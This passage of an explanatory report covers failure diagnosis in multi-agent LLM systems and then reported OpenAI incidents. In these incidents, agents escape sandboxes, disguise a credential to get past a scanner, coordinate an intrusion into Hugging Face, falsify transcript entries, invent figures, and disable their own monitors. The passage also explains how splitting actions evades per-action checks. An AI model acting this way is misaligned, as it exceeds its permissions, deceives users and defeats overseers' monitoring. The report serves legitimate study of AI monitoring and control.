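| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, failing to recognise that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Withholding information, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking only that code compiles |

In one trace, a supervising agent tried to log in to a phone app with an email address, but the app required a phone number as the username. The agent that had read the app's documentation never told the supervisor this, and the supervisor never asked. Blaming one step of one agent leaves out the other agent's part in the failure, while the label "information withholding" at least describes the exchange between them.

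Three experts tested the categories by independently labelling 15 traces, five per round, and refining the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

People built the scheme, and OpenAI's o1 model then used it to label all 1,642 traces, which produced the shares in the table. With examples in its prompt, o1 agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is more informative because, as with rare abnormal runs, a judge can reach high accuracy by seldom reporting a failure. Without the examples, kappa fell to 0.58, so a team that writes a judge prompt from definitions alone will probably get worse labels.

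The failure categories have led to fixes. In ChatDev, for example, an agent in a junior role could end the discussion without the consent of the agent acting as chief executive. Giving the chief executive agent the last word contributed to a 9.4% increase in the success rate. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised success by 15.6% on a set of programming tasks.

### How MAESTRO counted silent failures

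*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler list of failure types to measure how many failures are silent. The study ran three multi-agent system designs with six small and mid-sized Gemini and GPT models, limiting each run to at most ten minutes. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct and, with access to signals from the run, classified any failure.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Counted as |
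|---|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.61% | Silent |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% | Silent |
| Empty answer | 15.96% | Explicit |
| Exception (the program raised an error) | 6.38% | Explicit |
| Timeout | 1.86% | Explicit |
| Other | 0.54% | Explicit |

The paper reports that, in total, 75.17% of failed runs were silent and 24.84% were explicit, although the first two rows add up to 75.27%. The percentages are consistent with a total of 376 failed runs.

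Ordinary monitoring can miss some failures labeled "explicit." Exceptions and timeouts, which an ordinary alert would catch, make up 8.24% of the failures. An empty answer raises no error unless someone has written a check for it, as the user of the personal assistant found during 13 hours without replies. Without such a check, about 91% of the failures would be silent.

The researchers also gave three other models the final responses, the correct answers and the same list of failure types, but no signals from the runs. They often agreed on whether a run had failed but disagreed about how. For example, one system had replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. GPT-OSS-120B classified the reply as an empty answer and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as a wrong fact. Neither label fits an honest refusal, but the first counts as an explicit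 failure and the second as a silent one, so the 75% depends partly on which model classified the runs.

Without signals from the run, the judges also had trouble recognising exceptions and timeouts. In one kind of failure, a system found the correct answer but kept reviewing it until time ran out. A judge that read only the text could count this as a success because the text contained the right answer.

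### When a judge's verdict is enough

A judge's mistakes on single traces can partly cancel out when a team only needs totals. If 100 failed runs contain a certain MAST failure, o1 with examples in the prompt would, at its average rates, find 77 of them and wrongly add about 15 others, for a total of about 92. That total is accurate enough to decide which problem to work on first, but a team shouldn't use the list of runs to decide which customers to compensate, because it misses 23 runs and wrongly includes about 15. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found something similar in the hand-built systems. All three of their methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, although none found more than 9% of the steps where those errors occurred.

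A judge model that tends to choose late steps will attribute too many failures to agents that act late. Having it read more traces won't fix this, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Switching to a new judge model can also change each agent's failure total even if the agents stay the same, so a team comparing two months should use the same judge and prompt for both.

Sorting also needs relatively few traces if the categories are broad. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a taxonomy based on 3,211 failed runs. Samples of 50 runs contained all 11 of its middle-level categories and 81% of its 26 most detailed ones. Finding 99% of the detailed categories took 2,000 runs.

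Exceptions and timeouts don't need a judge, because the trace already records errors and durations. A check against the shop's database can show whether an export is complete. Attribution methods assume that the run failed, so a judge that mistakes a good run for a failed one will go on to blame one of its steps.

For a single failure, a developer can test whether a judge named the right step. DeFA's model only predicts what a correction would have done, but the developer can make the correction and replay the run 20 times with it and 20 times without it. That takes 40 partial runs, compared with 800 to search every step. If the correction doesn't raise the success rate, either the judge chose the wrong step or the correction was a bad one.

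A person has to read the trace when nobody can replay the run because it moved money or relied on a web page that has since changed. A person also has to read it when the right result depends on expertise or on what the user intended, as it did for the security flaws that researchers traced by hand. At the pace of the Who&When experts, one person can diagnose about 17 failures in a working day. A judge can help choose which failures to diagnose and suggest where in each trace to start.

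## Long-running agents at OpenAI and the records of their actions

The longest traces in Who&When have 130 steps, which a person can read in one sitting. OpenAI has models that may work on one problem for days or weeks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI posted on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when staff used one of these models inside the company. The same model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry.

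### Persistence that earlier evaluations had not revealed

Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the environment that restricts what an agent can access, but the new model often kept looking for a way around those limits.

In one case, OpenAI was evaluating the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

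Earlier models had stopped attempting the GitHub step. A test that ended after half an hour would have shown this model staying in its sandbox too. Long runs also give rare behaviour more chances to occur and let small error rates add up. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, so the risk in each hour may also rise as a run goes on.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like this one.

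### Why checking each action can miss a violation

In another incident, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner detected a credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and stated this purpose both to the user and in its written reasoning.

A harmless example shows why a check on single actions has trouble with this. Suppose a shop lets its support agent refund up to $50 without approval, and a customer wants $120 back for a broken lamp:

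```
step 1   refund $120 for the lamp    blocked: needs approval
step 2   refund $40 for the lamp     allowed
step 3   refund $40 for the lamp     allowed
step 4   refund $40 for the lamp     allowed
```

Each of the last three refunds is within the limit, but together they add up to the refund that needed approval. The developers could limit the total refunded per item, which would catch this sequence but not an agent that sends the customer a $120 voucher, because nobody has set a limit on vouchers. A stricter limit on the total per customer would wrongly flag three legitimate refunds for three different broken items. Step 1 shows that the agent knew it needed approval before it carried on without it, but a monitor has to read step 1 together with the later steps to notice this.

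OpenAI's new monitor therefore reviews the whole trace as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It is a blocking check because it can pause the session and alert the user. After a false alarm, the user can let the work continue.

### A replay test without figures

OpenAI also turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to retain instructions for longer and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. To test the new safeguards, it reran a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were all low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

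The post doesn't give the number of tasks, the share of actions caught or the rate of false alarms. There must have been some false alarms, because OpenAI calls the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. The reruns also didn't always repeat the original misbehaviour, and a rerun in which the model behaves well can't show whether the monitor would have caught the misbehaviour.

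The severity ratings are debatable as well. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command did no damage only because it happened to time out. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since access returned several weeks before the post. Like the other results, this is the company's own claim, and it covers only the internal use of one model. A week before the post, agents in OpenAI's security evaluations had been attacking Hugging Face.

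The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomed the pause but warned that a developer who keeps patching issues one at a time is "sitting on a time bomb". Evaluations built from past incidents carry this risk because they cover only failures that somebody noticed. OpenAI found that better results on its new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. By early December, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every situation, and reported mixed results on how well evaluations predict behaviour in use. Models that scored better on one evaluation also tended to behave better in use. But models that often reason about how they are being tested heeded warnings more often in use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect.

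### How METR checked that it had the records

The attack on Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a test program through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls isolating them from the internet, and compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

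Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised in a shared internal system, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

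For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set. The investigators repeated the test and concluded that the agents in the new set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

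The board was an independent record, so it could reveal gaps in the transcripts.

### What the agents did and why

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

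The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did.

Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't break into 30–40% of the test programs through the specified flaw. Agents assigned these programs had found another way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They hoped to find details of the scorer at Hugging Face. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

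The evidence for this motive comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. A model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When made to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to inspect these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. It seems well supported that agents were interested in the scorer, but less clear exactly how many had it as their main motive.

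The investigators could not determine why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, all stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The scope agreed with OpenAI excluded other questions, such as how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well the safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

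### False entries and unreliable analysts

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. One entry shows the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL". The agents were testing ways to deceive a scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler falsifications, since a successful one would look like a normal entry. An agent that can alter its own trace can defeat any check that relies on that trace, so traces have to be recorded where the agent can't alter them.

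The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The spans in an OpenTelemetry trace would have included these timestamps.

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The limited accuracy of model judges was a serious problem at this scale. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's disguised attempt to plant harmful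 code but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but are not confident they would have detected them. Still, people could not have read this much material in the time available.

### Explaining harm and preventing it

The investigators arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, so their work came too late to stop this attack. It could still explain the harm and perhaps help prevent the next one.

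An earlier warning came on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the internal system they were already using to exchange messages. OpenAI paused several evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given agents control of the system, and replaced the system with a clean copy. These steps did not remove the cause, and by 8 July, the day after OpenAI restarted the evaluations, the agents had set up new message boards.

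Other failures took longer to discover. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an internal OpenAI model that was looking for revenue data. The model tried access keys that other people had exposed online, failed to get the data, then invented the figures and claimed that they came from the requested website. OpenAI discovered this silent failure ten days later. Another case, from July, took 22 days to discover.

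OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) presents a system intended to react sooner. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes its layers. Small classifiers first screen patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the longer history. The reviewer also gets a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers don't flag, in case they missed something.

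The reviewer checks everything from OpenAI's own coding agents and its most advanced training runs. It does this at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. Because a single turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through this system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack, so the replay is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack.

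A live incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is one success, and nobody can count the incidents the monitor missed. All these figures come from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR and three other organisations began independently evaluating the company's safeguards and monitoring in November.

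### When written reasoning leaves out the aim

METR's account of the agents' motives depends on the agents having written down what they were trying to do. Even agents that wanted to falsify the record of their actions showed no interest in changing their written reasoning, seemingly because they assumed the scorer would not read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. An agent that expected to be penalized for its reasoning might write down something other than its actual aims.

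In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes it more important to audit more than that reasoning. The next month, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened their own monitoring during coding jobs. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that the company had no "satisfying explanation".

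The summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol agents wrote to continue long runs sometimes included instructions to hide mistakes. One agent that couldn't find historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. Counting these summaries can't show whether Astra hides fewer mistakes or just writes down less often that it is hiding them. The check that Kaynar and colleagues tested, which compares an agent's answer with its tool results, could catch an invented value even if the summary didn't mention it.
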